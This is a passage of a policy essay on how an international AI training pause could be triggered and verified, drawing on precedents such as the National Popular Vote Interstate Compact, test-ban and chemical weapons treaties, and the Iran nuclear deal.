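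Real governments also base treaty decisions on what other governments do. Around 2010 the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reported that some states had linked their ratification of the test-ban treaty to that of the United States. Russia later revoked its ratification, saying it wanted to match the United States, which had not ratified the treaty. The United States and China joined the Paris Agreement together.

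To see how this affects the odds, suppose in the example that relations between the great powers are equally likely to be good or bad. Each state joins with a probability of 0.98 when relations are good and 0.82 when they are bad, so the average is still 0.9.

| Condition | Independent decisions | Decisions that depend on relations |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| At least eight | 0.93 | 0.87 |
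| At least eight, including two named states | 0.78 | 0.76 |

When states' decisions to join are correlated, a pledge that requires every state to join is more likely to take effect than if they decided independently. A pledge that lets a few states stay out becomes less likely to take effect, because bad relations can keep several out at once, which may be more than the pledge allows.

The condition also affects how likely each state is to join. The 0.9 would probably be lower if eight signatures were enough, because a state could then stay out and still benefit from the others' pause.

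### What to measure for AI

A pause treaty with a share requirement would need to specify what the shares measure. Training compute, the computing power that developers use to train models, is the obvious candidate because it is close to what a pause would stop. Konstantin Pilz and three colleagues estimated in 2025 that the United States hosted about 75 percent of the computing power in a dataset of 500 AI supercomputers, and China about 15 percent. Their dataset covered perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the world's total, and Chinese machines are especially hard to count.

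On those figures, the United States could meet a two-thirds requirement by itself, and all countries except China could together meet an 80 percent requirement. The United States and China would both be necessary only above 85 percent. A requirement that high would have the same effect as naming the two countries, except that the countries needed could change as the shares do.

States' shares of AI compute could change quickly. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months. If China's compute doubled that fast while everyone else's doubled once a year, China's share would rise from 15 to 26 percent in three years, less time than the Chemical Weapons Convention took to enter into force. Fixing the shares in a base year, as the Montreal Protocol did, would stop states from building data centres to gain bargaining power. But after a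 few years, the fixed shares might leave out a state that had become essential.

Another difficulty is deciding which state a chip counts towards. In 2025 OpenAI and several partners announced a huge data centre in Abu Dhabi. Its chips would count towards the United Arab Emirates if the treaty went by location, but mostly towards the United States if it went by who used them for training. A state can also hide chips, and would have a reason to if it wanted to avoid becoming essential.

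Chip production is even more concentrated, but in different states. A LessWrong post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Technical Governance Team describes the supply chain. American companies, mainly Nvidia, design the vast majority of AI chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all of them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the chips' finest features. Two Korean companies and an American one dominate the market for the fast memory the chips need. China is trying to reproduce each step, but progress is slow.

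A pause that took effect once the leading chip-making states had joined could leave out China, whose companies would go on training with the chips they already had. Chip-making states matter more for keeping a pause going than for starting one, since they can deny new chips to outsiders. Taiwan would also be hard to count, because most governments do not recognise it as a state. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) suggests copying Taiwan's position under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan is not a party to that treaty, but it says it is bound by the treaty's principles and lets international inspectors into its nuclear facilities.

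The list of states that must join is shortest if it includes only those with frontier developers. A researchers' walkout proposed in May 2026 listed seven labs, all owned by American or Chinese companies. In the 2026 version of their paper, Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused and nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, they expect the next closest developer would take a couple of years to catch up.

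For a pause starting now, the condition should name the United States and China. Also requiring a minimum share of global compute would add little except arguments about data, and requiring a minimum number of other states would mainly be useful later. The pause could bind the two leaders as soon as both had ratified, and give them a year or so to bring in the states most likely to catch up. Either country could block the pause by refusing to join, but no activation condition can prevent that, because a pause that left out either one would not stop much AI development.

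### What the draft AI treaties require

Model treaties define what a pause would ban in much more detail than when it would start. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the fifteen articles of the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted. The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22. Its closing articles, where treaties usually set out their entry into force, cover reviews, revisions and withdrawal. They schedule a review conference for three years after entry into force but don't specify what would trigger entry into force.

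The rest of the draft implies that the list of states that must join has two members, the United States and China. They are the only initial members of the Executive Council, which can act only if both agree. Inspectors from both countries must approve any training run above the lower limit. In their notes, Scher and colleagues say that no agreement would be viable unless both were parties.

The council could amend the agreement without other states' votes, which makes it quicker to adapt but less attractive to a country such as France. A related text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, shares power more widely. Its council has 15 seats, five of them for the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and a quorum is ten, so in principle it could meet without the United States and China. Every party must accept any amendment to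 the main articles. The closing articles also do not say how many states must ratify.

The other proposals are no more detailed on this point. Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, proposed a treaty in 2025 under which AI safety institutes could pause development if they found the risks unacceptable. It says the treaty would need to include the United States and China to be effective. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) drafted a treaty, open to every state, that would ban training above 10^24 operations and enter into force after a 60-day wait.

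Governments have set a more precise threshold in a treaty that does not limit AI training. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, takes effect after five ratifications, including at least three from Council members. Five small European states could therefore bring it into force. That is reasonable for a convention on human rights and the rule of law, because each party can apply it at home whatever the others do.

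The MIRI team argues that a pause can work without every state if its members control the chip supply, track large groups of chips and stop their own citizens from helping outside projects. Members would offer access to computing power for approved uses to states that join, and would cut off chips to those that don't. As a last resort, the proposed agreement would allow sabotage or military strikes against a project to build superintelligence.

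This would reduce the number of states that must agree before the pause starts, but it would put pressure on the rest instead of seeking their consent. A government that rejected the case for a pause would see two rivals divide control of a valuable technology. The team also admits that outsiders could improve their algorithms until they needed fewer chips, though it expects this to take many years for a country with few chips. Until the members located existing stocks, they could not be sure how few chips the outsiders had.

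### Deadlines for joining

Unlike Kickstarter campaigns, treaties usually stay open indefinitely. Britain and France ratified the test-ban treaty in 1998, and their ratifications still count towards the 44 it needs to take effect. In 1789, the US Congress sent the states a constitutional amendment on its members' pay, with no deadline for approval. The amendment took effect in 1992, and approvals that some states had given two centuries earlier still counted.

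A state's ratification of an AI pause could become outdated before enough other states join. A government might ratify when the training limit is just above its best model. If the last state needed joined five years later, the pause could require giving up a whole generation of models, and the government then in power would probably withdraw instead. A pledge that expired after two years unless renewed would be a better guide to what the state would do. It would also limit how long the state must stand ready to pause while others decide, making it less risky to pledge early.

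However, a deadline can backfire. An unwilling state can let the time run out without having to refuse, and a more willing government might take office too late to join. A deadline can also invite a last-minute rush like the one among the Purdue students.

Some commodity agreements, which governments make to manage trade in goods such as cocoa, set minimum shares of exports and imports that the members must cover by a given date. If too few governments have joined by then, those that have can meet and decide whether to put the agreement into force among themselves. This avoids negotiating again, but it also gives a reluctant state reason to expect that the others may go ahead without it. The same expectation made the ten-signature condition fail in the ten-state example. A pause treaty could avoid this problem by letting the willing states waive every requirement except the signatures of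 the United States and China.

### Steps that need not wait

States can prepare for a treaty before it binds them. Robert Floyd, who heads the test-ban treaty's preparatory commission, told Kommersant that the treaty's monitoring network has more than 90 percent of its planned 337 facilities and already sends data to the states that have signed. Russia finished the last of its 32 stations in December 2023, the month after it revoked its ratification. In 2026, about 250 experts from more than 60 countries practised an on-site inspection in Namibia, although real inspections cannot begin until the treaty enters into force.

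States can also apply a treaty provisionally, by agreeing to follow some or all of it before it takes effect. Governments applied the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade this way from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995. Provisional application may suit a pause if the leading states want to stop before their legislatures have finished voting, but each state can usually end its provisional application on short notice.

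Scher and colleagues propose a sequence of smaller steps between the United States and China. The two countries' leaders would first issue a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other essential systems. The two governments would then open secure lines between their AI officials, tell each other every year where their large data centres are, and give notice of major training runs. Before accepting any limit on training, they would test ways to check what chips are doing.

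Most of these preparations are worth making even if the pause never starts, so they do not need an activation condition. But a partial halt that deepened as more states joined would have the same weakness as Bagnoli and Lipman's two streetlights. It is safer to expand the preparations as states join and start the halt all at once.

Preparation would also shorten the gap between the last ratification and the halt. The draft on the *If Anyone Builds It* site gives each state 120 days after entry into force to find its large groups of chips and move them to monitored sites. Governments that had already counted their chips could do this faster. A 180-day wait like the test-ban treaty's would be dangerous in an AI pause, because it is about as long as the lead that Scher and colleagues think the United States has over China. A developer that saw the halt coming could use those six months to finish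 one last, larger model.

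## What does the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact show?

Eighteen American states and the District of Columbia have passed laws that will bind them only if enough other states pass the same law. Their agreement, the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, would change how Americans elect their president. The first state joined in 2007, and enough others may join soon after the November 2026 elections.

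### How the compact works

Americans elect their president indirectly, through electors. Each state appoints as many electors as it has members of Congress, the District of Columbia appoints three, and a candidate needs 270 of the 538 electoral votes to win. Every state except Maine and Nebraska gives all its electors to the candidate who came first in that state. A candidate can therefore lose the national vote and still become president, as happened in 1876, 1888, 2000 and 2016. Campaigns also concentrate on a few states that either party might win.

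The Constitution lets each state's legislature decide how the state appoints its electors. Under the compact, each member state would appoint the electors of the candidate with the most votes nationwide, including votes cast in non-member states. National Popular Vote, the campaign group that drafted the compact, gives the example of 2004, when 55 percent of California's voters chose John Kerry. With the compact in force, all 55 of California's electors would have gone to George W. Bush, who won about three million more votes than Kerry nationally.

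The compact takes effect only once its members together hold at least 270 electoral votes. From then on, the winner of the national popular vote will become president, whatever the other states do.

According to National Popular Vote, members wait because a state that acted alone would let the rest of the country choose its electors and get nothing in return. If a group of states that all favor one party acted with fewer than 270 electoral votes, it could help only the other party. In 2024 the members held 209 votes, and Kamala Harris carried all of those states. Without the 270-vote condition, they would have given all 209 to Donald Trump, who won the national vote. If Harris had won the national vote, she would have gained almost nothing, because she already had nearly all their electors.

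The idea of a conditional law came up soon after the 2000 election, which Bush won with fewer popular votes than Al Gore. On 30 December 2000, Brent White of Seattle suggested online that states could give their electors to the national winner. The next day Tony Anderson Solgard of Minneapolis replied that no state would do this unless others did too, and proposed a law that would take effect "when X number of states agree". National Popular Vote claims that no proposal before its own set the condition at a majority of electoral votes. But Ballotpedia's *National Popular Vote Interstate Compact* quotes a December 2001 article by the law professors Akhil and Vikram Amar, whose model law would apply "if and only if" participating states had at least 270 electors, which is a majority.

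### The text

The compact is 888 words long, and each member enacts it as a state law. Minnesota Legislature's *Agreement Among the States to Elect the President by National Popular Vote* requires the laws to be "in substantially the same form", which allows small differences. For instance, the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act Relative to the Agreement Among the States* words the rule on who may join a little differently. Because every member promises the same thing, nobody has to judge whether another state's promise is comparable, which was a recurring problem for the EU's climate offer after Copenhagen.

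Members must meet the 270-vote condition for each presidential election. The compact takes effect when states with a majority of electoral votes have enacted it, but it governs an election only if members still hold a majority on 20 July of that year, six months before the inauguration. They could lose their majority if a state left, if a census moved electoral votes elsewhere, or if Congress enlarged the House of Representatives or admitted a new state. The rule on electors would then not apply until an election year in which members again held a majority on 20 July.

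A new census could end a narrow majority. The states in the compact at the time had a net loss of one electoral vote after each of the 2010 and 2020 censuses. If the compact took effect with 273 votes, a net loss of four after the 2030 census would suspend it for the 2032 election.

A member can withdraw at any time by repealing its law. A withdrawal in the last six months of a president's term takes effect only after the next president or vice president has qualified for office. The compact sets no penalty for leaving and creates no body to enforce it.

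### Who joined

National Popular Vote announced the compact in February 2006, and Maryland became the first member in April 2007.

| Years | New members | Electoral votes held afterwards (at today's numbers) |
|---|---|---|
| 2007–2011 | Maryland, New Jersey, Illinois, Hawaii, Washington, Massachusetts, District of Columbia, Vermont, California | 130 |
| 2013–2014 | Rhode Island, New York | 162 |
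| 2018–2019 | Connecticut, Colorado, Delaware, New Mexico, Oregon | 195 |
| 2023–2024 | Minnesota, Maine | 209 |
| 2026 | Virginia | 222 |

Votebeat's *Democrats are within reach of neutering the Electoral College* (2026) confirmed on 30 November that the compact had 222 electoral votes, 48 short of the 270 it needs.

Nearly all the members joined while Democrats controlled both the legislature and the governor's office. According to Ballotpedia, this was true of 15 of the 17 states that had joined by March 2026, while Hawaii and New York had divided governments. Virginia joined in April after Democrats won full control, as NPR's *Virginia joins a national effort* (2026) reported. No Republican governor has signed the compact, although a few Republican-controlled chambers have passed it, including Arizona's House in 2016.

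In Gallup's polls, Republican support for replacing the Electoral College fell from 54 percent in 2011 to 19 percent in late 2016, just after Trump won the presidency but lost the national popular vote. When a pledge takes years to come into force, people have time to find out whether they would gain from it, and some change their minds.

Signing had almost no consequences for a state while the total was far from 270, yet most states refused. Membership is therefore some evidence that a state's ruling party supported a national vote. It is weaker evidence of what the members would sacrifice. California and New York are safe Democratic states that presidential campaigns mostly ignore, so a national vote would make their voters more important.

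Battleground states would lose their extra influence under the compact, and some have declined to join even when Democrats ran them. Nevada's legislature passed the compact in 2019, but Governor Steve Sisolak, a Democrat, vetoed it. Even with Nevada's six electoral votes, the compact would have been about 75 short of taking effect. Sisolak evidently took the pledge seriously, since a governor who thought it would never take effect could have signed it and pleased his party. Nevada's legislature tried again in 2023 with a constitutional amendment, which did not get the second vote it needed in 2025. Democrats fully controlled Michigan's government in 2023 and 2024, but the compact got no further than a committee there.

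### The last 48 votes

From January 2027, Democrats will have full control of government in five battleground states that have not joined the compact: Arizona (11 electoral votes), Michigan (15), Nevada (6), Pennsylvania (19) and Wisconsin (10). If no other states join, the compact needs Pennsylvania, Michigan and any two of the other three by 20 July 2028 to apply to that year's election.

Votebeat reports that Pennsylvania's governor and the incoming Senate leaders in Arizona and Michigan are open to joining the compact. Nevada's governor-elect, Aaron Ford, supports it, according to The Center Square's *Midterms Could Prove Fatal to Electoral College*. Arizona's governor, Katie Hobbs, has supported it in the past, but NPR's *An effort to circumvent the Electoral College may be within reach* (2026) reports that she has not commented recently on whether her state should join. She may have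 found it easier to support the compact when Arizona's joining could not have brought it into force, though she may be waiting to see what the new legislature does.

Trent England of the group Save Our States, an opponent of the compact, suggested to The Center Square that Democratic lawmakers might support it to placate their party's left wing, because it costs less than the spending the left also wants. That motive was plausible in a state like Maryland in 2007 but is weaker in Pennsylvania in 2027, where the governor could be giving up the state's importance in the next election by signing.

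No member has left in almost twenty years. Bills to repeal the compact failed in Connecticut, Maryland, New Jersey and Washington. A campaign for a ballot measure to withdraw Washington submitted no signatures by the deadline at the end of 2021. The most serious challenge was in Colorado, where opponents forced a referendum in 2020 and lost with 47.7 percent of the vote. This record is encouraging about whether pledges last, but the compact has not yet taken effect and so does its opponents little harm. They have had little reason to spend money on repeal, and will have much more once members hold 270 electoral votes.

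### Does Congress have to approve?

The Constitution forbids a state to "enter into any Agreement or Compact with another State" without Congress's consent, but the Supreme Court has never applied this clause literally. In *Virginia v. Tennessee* (1893), it held that states need consent only for agreements that would increase their political power at the expense of the federal government.

Sightline Institute's *The National Popular Vote Interstate Compact Requires No Congressional Approval* (2021) relies heavily on a later case about another agreement with an activation condition. The Multistate Tax Compact, which coordinated taxes on companies that operate in several states, was to take effect once seven states had joined, and enough had done so by 1967. The members asked Congress for its consent, met fierce opposition from businesses and went ahead without it. In *U.S. Steel v. Multistate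 Tax Commission* (1978), the Court upheld the compact because it gave its members no powers they lacked without it. Supporters of the national vote compact say the same is true of theirs, since any state could already give its electors to the national winner.

Opponents reply that states with 270 electoral votes could together decide who becomes president, which no state could do alone. The compact would make the electors of non-member states irrelevant to the result. It would also practically end the House of Representatives' role of choosing the president when no candidate has a majority of electors. Some critics also argue that a single national count under 51 different sets of election rules would deny voters equal protection of the law.

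Josh Douglas, an election law professor at the University of Kentucky, told Votebeat that whether the compact is lawful is "a close call". He expects a lawsuit if the compact gets enough members, and thinks it could well reach the Supreme Court. Twenty years after states began signing, the members still do not know whether the compact is lawful, and they may not find out until a few months before an election.

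### Could a state leave after seeing the polls?

Suppose the compact has 273 electoral votes and Republicans have regained control of Arizona. In September of an election year, polls suggest the Democratic candidate will win the national vote but lose too many battleground states to win under the old rules. Arizona repeals the compact and keeps its 11 electors for the Republican. The other members have only 262, so the Democrat needs eight more from states outside the compact, and she may not get them.

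The compact's text forbids this, because Arizona's withdrawal could not take effect until the next president had qualified. National Popular Vote argues that an interstate compact is a contract, so it overrides any conflicting state law until the state has left in the way the compact allows. The Constitution also bars states from passing laws that impair contracts. In *New York v. New Jersey* (2023), the Supreme Court applied contract law to the right to leave a compact, and it let New Jersey leave an agreement about policing New York's harbour largely because the text did not specify whether a member could leave.

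Arizona would also have a serious argument. The Constitution lets each state's legislature choose how the state appoints its electors. In *McPherson v. Blacker* (1892), the Supreme Court quoted with approval a Senate report saying that a legislature could take this power back at any time. If so, the legislature that joined the compact could not sign away a later legislature's power. Arizona's case would be stronger if Congress had never consented to the compact, because congressional consent turns a compact into federal law.

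The dispute matters mainly between 20 July and election day. Since 2022, federal law has required states to appoint electors under laws they enacted before election day, so no legislature can wait for the votes and then change the rules. National Popular Vote adds that a repeal must pass committees, two chambers (in nearly every state) and the governor, and that in most states a new law takes effect immediately only with a supermajority. A determined legislature might still complete a repeal in three months.

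### What would carry over to a pause

Countries could copy the compact's use of ordinary legislation. Each member state has already passed the law it will need, so the earlier members will not have to vote again when the last state joins. Their governments have changed hands several times, and opponents have always had to repeal the law to undo it. Opponents of an American law that halted AI training once China stopped would also have to repeal it.

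Slow growth like the compact's would be a bigger problem for an AI pause, because a training limit goes out of date as models improve, while the promise Maryland made in 2007 still means the same thing today.

A pause would probably also face its first serious legal challenge when it took effect, since that is when AI companies would have to stop. Governments can prepare for this. France, for example, can ask its Constitutional Council to rule on a treaty before ratifying it. American federal courts do not give advisory opinions, so the United States would have to rely on careful drafting and an act of Congress.

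A country that stays out of an AI pause can gain a lasting lead, but a battleground state benefits from staying out of the compact only if its refusal keeps the total below 270 electoral votes. If the compact took effect without Wisconsin, for example, Wisconsin would lose its special influence anyway, because its ten electors could no longer change the result.

Supporters of the compact also know exactly how many electoral votes they need. It applies only when its members hold at least 270, which is enough to decide every election. An AI pause has no comparable threshold.

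Members of the compact could also see at once whether the others were complying. Each state publishes its vote count and the names of its electors, and Congress counts the electors' votes in January. If a member cheated, another could sue it in the Supreme Court, whose rulings both states have long obeyed. A constitutional law professor at Willamette University told NPR that relying on 51 separate election authorities would "sow discord and distrust", and wanted a federal body to do the counting. John Koza, who chairs National Popular Vote, answered that every state already certifies its results and somebody only has to add them up.

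That answer assumes that non-members will keep publishing vote totals that officials can add up. In 2021 North Dakota's Senate passed a bill to keep the state's count secret until the electors had met. The bill was meant to obstruct the compact, but legislators later rewrote it as a call for a study. Andy Craig of the Cato Institute, whom Ballotpedia quotes, warns that a state could also adopt a way of choosing electors that produces no clear popular vote total. Countries outside an AI pause would have far more to hide than a vote count, and no federal law would require them to report it.

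The six-month limit on withdrawals works because members have to keep their promise only once every four years, on dates known in advance. It protects the period from the party conventions to the inauguration and lets states withdraw at any other time. A pause has to hold every day, so a similar rule would have no single period to protect.

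## Should the pledge wait for signatures or for verified compliance?

If the United States and China agreed that a pause should bind them once both had joined, they would still have to decide what counts as joining. If signing is enough, the pause starts on a known date, but a state that secretly keeps training will gain on the one that stops. If each state must first prove that it has stopped, neither can exploit the other by cheating, but the pause may never start.

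### Why nobody stops first

A signature trigger is dangerous because an honest state may stop before it learns that the other state has not. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower. In its main example, the follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that had halted. Catching up takes longer than the original lag because the follower gets about 81 percent of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader, and it gains less from them as the gap closes. A leader that could discover the cheating and restart within a year would therefore still be ahead. But a follower with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months. These figures come from a scenario, and nobody has measured the real ones.

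Under a compliance trigger, each state promises to stop training once inspectors confirm that the other has stopped. If two states make this promise, both can keep it only by continuing to train, because each would have to stop after the other. Better inspectors wouldn't help, since they would correctly report that neither had stopped. Two states that promise only to pause if the other does can keep their word by stopping together.

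### Starting together

The simplest way to keep states from waiting for each other to stop is a common start date. If both states promise to halt on 1 June, neither has to see the other stop first. Each is still vulnerable to the other's cheating for as long as it takes to detect, so the date should leave enough time to put inspectors in place, but not enough for developers to finish one last model.

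Another way is to stop in small matched steps, with a check after each. Iran and six world powers did this under an interim agreement that took effect in January 2014, before their nuclear deal of 2015. Iran limited its enrichment of uranium, and the other governments released $4.2 billion of Iran's frozen money in instalments. Some instalments depended on inspectors confirming that Iran had diluted part of its most highly enriched uranium. A side that thought it had been cheated could withdraw after losing one instalment's worth.

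For AI, the steps could lead towards a rule that the forecasting group AI Futures Project proposes in *How to pace the US frontier*. Companies would spend all their computing power on inference (running finished models for users). Suppose two countries each spend half of their computing power on research into more capable models, and cut that share by ten points a month. In Gan's model, the speed of progress depends on the square root of the computing power spent on research, so the first cut, from 50 to 40 percent, would slow progress by only about 11 percent. The fifth, from 10 percent to zero, would remove about 45 percent of the original speed, so most of the temptation to cheat would come at the end.

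Five equal reductions in speed would take the share from 50 percent to 32, 18, 8, 2 and 0. At the last step, inspectors would have to tell 2 percent from zero, which would be harder than checking any of the earlier cuts. The steps would take months, during which training would continue.

A third way to begin is to apply the treaty provisionally. Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows this for all or part of a treaty if the treaty provides for it or the states agree to it in some other way. Unless they have agreed otherwise, a state can stop applying it by telling the others that it doesn't intend to join.

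Provisional application can have serious legal consequences. In 2014 an arbitration tribunal ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos under the Energy Charter Treaty, which Russia had signed and applied provisionally but never ratified. States that provisionally applied a whole pause treaty would still have to settle who stops first. If they applied only the articles on declaring chips and admitting inspectors, they could prepare for the halt without yet giving anything up.

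### Iran's two starting dates

The 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran's nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. It took effect before its main benefits began.

| Date | Stage | What it started |
|---|---|---|
| 14 July 2015 | Finalisation Day | Domestic reviews in Iran and the United States |
| 18 October 2015 | Adoption Day | Legal preparations, and work at Iran's nuclear sites |
| 16 January 2016 | Implementation Day | Sanctions relief, once inspectors had confirmed Iran's steps |

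Adoption Day came automatically 90 days after the UN Security Council endorsed the deal, unless the parties chose an earlier date, and did not depend on any proof. *Annex V*, the implementation plan on the website of the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), then required the EU to pass a regulation ending its nuclear sanctions and the United States to issue waivers, but neither would take effect until Implementation Day.

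Iran spent those months removing about two-thirds of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. It also shipped most of its enriched uranium to Russia and filled the core of its Arak reactor with concrete. In January the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) confirmed that Iran had finished, and the relief began the same day.

This sequence avoided a deadlock because the other side's part was mostly legal text, which it could write in advance and bring into force in a day. Iran's work took months, so Iran had to go first. Going first was still a risk, but Iran could see that the relief was ready before it finished dismantling its equipment.

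In an AI pause, both sides would have to make the same sacrifice, so neither could take Iran's role. They could still use two stages, with signatures starting the declarations and inspections, and the halt beginning once inspectors confirmed a baseline, meaning a reliable account of each side's chips and large data centres. Before halting, each state would need proof only that it could tell if the other didn't stop, and inspectors can establish that while both are still training.

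The first stage is also risky, because developers would keep improving their models. *AI breakout time*, a LessWrong post that treats the Iran deal as a precedent, argues that if the pause starts at a higher capability threshold, a cheat needs less time to build dangerous models, because better models speed up work on their successors. Signatures could therefore also trigger a standstill that bars training runs larger than those already completed. A breach of the standstill would matter less than a breach of the full halt, because the standstill would last only a few months.

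A state might also learn where its rival's data centres are and then delay the inspections of its own. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare partly because the openness needed to check compliance can threaten security. States could limit that risk by exchanging declarations on the same day and inspecting sites in matched batches, and a deadline would stop the first stage from dragging on.

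The Iran nuclear deal kept its list of starting requirements short. It gave Iran an extra year for some remaining work, and UN Security Council *Resolution 2231* (2015) left that work out of the report that would end the UN sanctions. An AI baseline could similarly cover the largest data centres first and leave the smaller ones until after the halt had begun.

Iran also agreed to provisionally apply the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, until its parliament ratified it. Parliament never did, and Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2021. A state that accepted AI inspections only provisionally could withdraw just as easily.

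### What inspectors would have to confirm

Verifying compliance with a pause would require evidence that large training runs had stopped at known data centres, and that those data centres held nearly all the chips capable of such runs. Even perfect evidence that the known sites had stopped would be little use if a state had 100,000 chips somewhere else.

The scale of frontier training makes it hard to hide. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, told Nautilus that OpenAI probably needed more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra, its leading model. A violator would have to pretend for that long that the chips were doing something else. Someone training a small model on a single computer might escape detection, but that would not advance the frontier.

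Few factories make the chips, and *The Closing Window* (2026) judges counting their output considerably easier than tracking chips that companies have already sold. Fithian points out that buyers leave long paper trails, partly because American companies report expensive equipment to claim tax deductions. Records of smuggled chips are much less reliable, and a government that wanted to hide chips could falsify its own records.

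Checking what the chips are doing is harder. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), checks on chip use work only on chips that inspectors already monitor, so they cannot rule out training in a secret data centre. The paper identifies a similar problem with monitoring research. Inspectors could scan users' requests and models' answers for forbidden work, but running a capable model takes relatively few chips, so they would have to monitor virtually all the relevant clusters to be confident of catching it.

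Even at declared sites, someone has to confirm that a chip supposedly answering customers isn't training a model. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* lists three technical checks, at least one of which its author would want before trusting this kind of verification to slow training substantially:

- Tests that account for more than 95 percent of a chip's computation or memory.
- Wiping the chips' memory every few minutes, so that a training run cannot build up.
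- Recomputing the chips' outputs to limit hidden communication between them to less than 0.01 percent of the traffic.

The author knew of no prototype that met any of these standards. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) surveys the wider set of tools, including chip tracking, inspections and export controls, but assesses only whether they are technically feasible. It leaves out the legal, commercial and sovereignty objections that governments would raise.

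Human inspectors could do much of the work of verifying compliance in 2026 if governments let them. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's frontier labs. They would have read-only access to code, internal messages and records of chip use, and could question staff and inspect equipment. AI companies already record much of this information for their own purposes. Inspectors could also compare chip makers' production and sales records with the chips that labs declare, then use satellite images and electricity data to look for missing chips.

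A first baseline therefore looks feasible for declared labs and new chips if both governments allow access. It would be much weaker for older chips whose locations are unknown.

### Checking the factory instead of the chip

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from universities in the United States, Britain and Canada proposed a "hardwired pause" that would make compliance easier to see. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which restrict the operations that training needs. Some of these could have a single approved model built into their circuits. The old chips would gradually go out of use as the new ones arrived. People could keep using AI while training stopped for perhaps ten years.

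Inspectors would then have less need to know what every chip was doing, because they could check what a handful of factories were making. Three of the researchers, Barry Eichengreen, Fithian and Wesley Holliday, note in a Mint op-ed that ASML makes all of the most advanced chip-printing machines, and that each one travels in containers on 20 trucks and three cargo planes.

The proposal would also help with a problem in Gan's model. He assumes that computing power doubles every six months even during a pause, so a cheat can catch up faster the longer the pause has lasted. The 12 months a follower needs to catch up shrink to 8.6 after a year of pause and 5.7 after two. Inspectors who took ten months to notice a breach would be in time at the start of the pause but too late a year later. If factories stopped making training-capable chips, the supply a cheat could draw on would stop growing.

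But a hardwired pause could not start quickly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rated inference-only manufacturing as moderately feasible within one to four years. It warned that users could probably repurpose some of today's inference chips for training without much effort, so designers would have to make future chips deliberately bad at training. Meanwhile, states would still need a census of existing chips and a way to check their use. China would also want proof of what Taiwan's factories were making, and Taiwan might not welcome inspectors from a government that claims the island.

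The proposal therefore seems better suited to keeping a pause going than to starting one. It also assumes that the United States and China both already want to pause, provided each can be confident that the other is doing so. It addresses how to provide that confidence, but Holliday told Nautilus that getting both countries to want a pause might be the hardest part.

### Who declares that the condition is met?

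If each state decides for itself whether others have complied, the condition can be stretched as easily as the EU's requirement of "comparable" emissions cuts. A government that no longer wants to pause can keep citing unexplained data centres as a reason not to. But a government is most likely to believe its own inspectors. Choussat and Khoja's plan would use American and Chinese teams, and the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's missile bases directly.

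Anthropic's June report on a pause envisions systems that let developers verify one another. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026), the checks would probably come from peer labs. Rival engineers would know where to look, but they would have a commercial reason to find fault. A state that wanted to cheat could also run a secret programme outside the companies.

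A vote spreads the responsibility, but the voting rule matters. The United States and China each have a veto on the council in the MIRI team's draft treaty. If that council also had to approve the baseline, either country could postpone the halt by withholding its vote.

The Iran deal gave this task to an independent agency, the IAEA. Its director general had to report whether Iran had taken the actions on an agreed list. When the Security Council received the report, earlier UN sanctions ended without another vote. Australia's climate authority had a less precisely defined task, and the government could ignore its answer. An AI inspector should similarly report facts, such as whether the chips at a site match the declaration, and the treaty should specify how closely the totals have to match before the halt starts.

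Fudan University's critique of the June report says there are no uniform, workable standards for verifying a pause and no independent body to apply them. Governments could start building such a body before a treaty takes effect. States that had signed the Chemical Weapons Convention set up a preparatory commission in 1993, which trained inspectors before the treaty took effect in 1997. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that countries with national AI institutes work together on technical capacity for verification.

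### Is Anthropic right to wait?

Anthropic's conditional statement of June 2026 depends on verification systems that do not exist yet. Its report defends this condition by saying that even detecting a violation, a lower standard than verifying compliance, is much harder for AI than for other technologies. The report also warns that earlier treaties took decades and that "we don't have that long" to build such systems.

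Choussat and Khoja think a slowdown doesn't need to wait for better verification technology. A system that protected every trade secret and resisted tampering by a hostile state might take years to develop. They think inspectors with physical access could enforce a slowdown now, which could buy time to develop such a system. In their view, what's lacking is political will.

Defenders can reply that companies and governments would not open their labs so widely. According to Fudan's analysis, eight American technology firms agreed in May 2026 to deploy their AI on classified military networks. Washington would be unlikely to show that work to Chinese inspectors. Choussat and Khoja answer that AI secrets already leak through staff, publications and hacking, so inspections would add little. But an inspector who can search everything learns more than a spy who gets one file. In Gan's model, a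 follower gets most of its progress from the leader, so extra leakage would especially hurt the side that was ahead. Gan leaves this harm out of his calculation.

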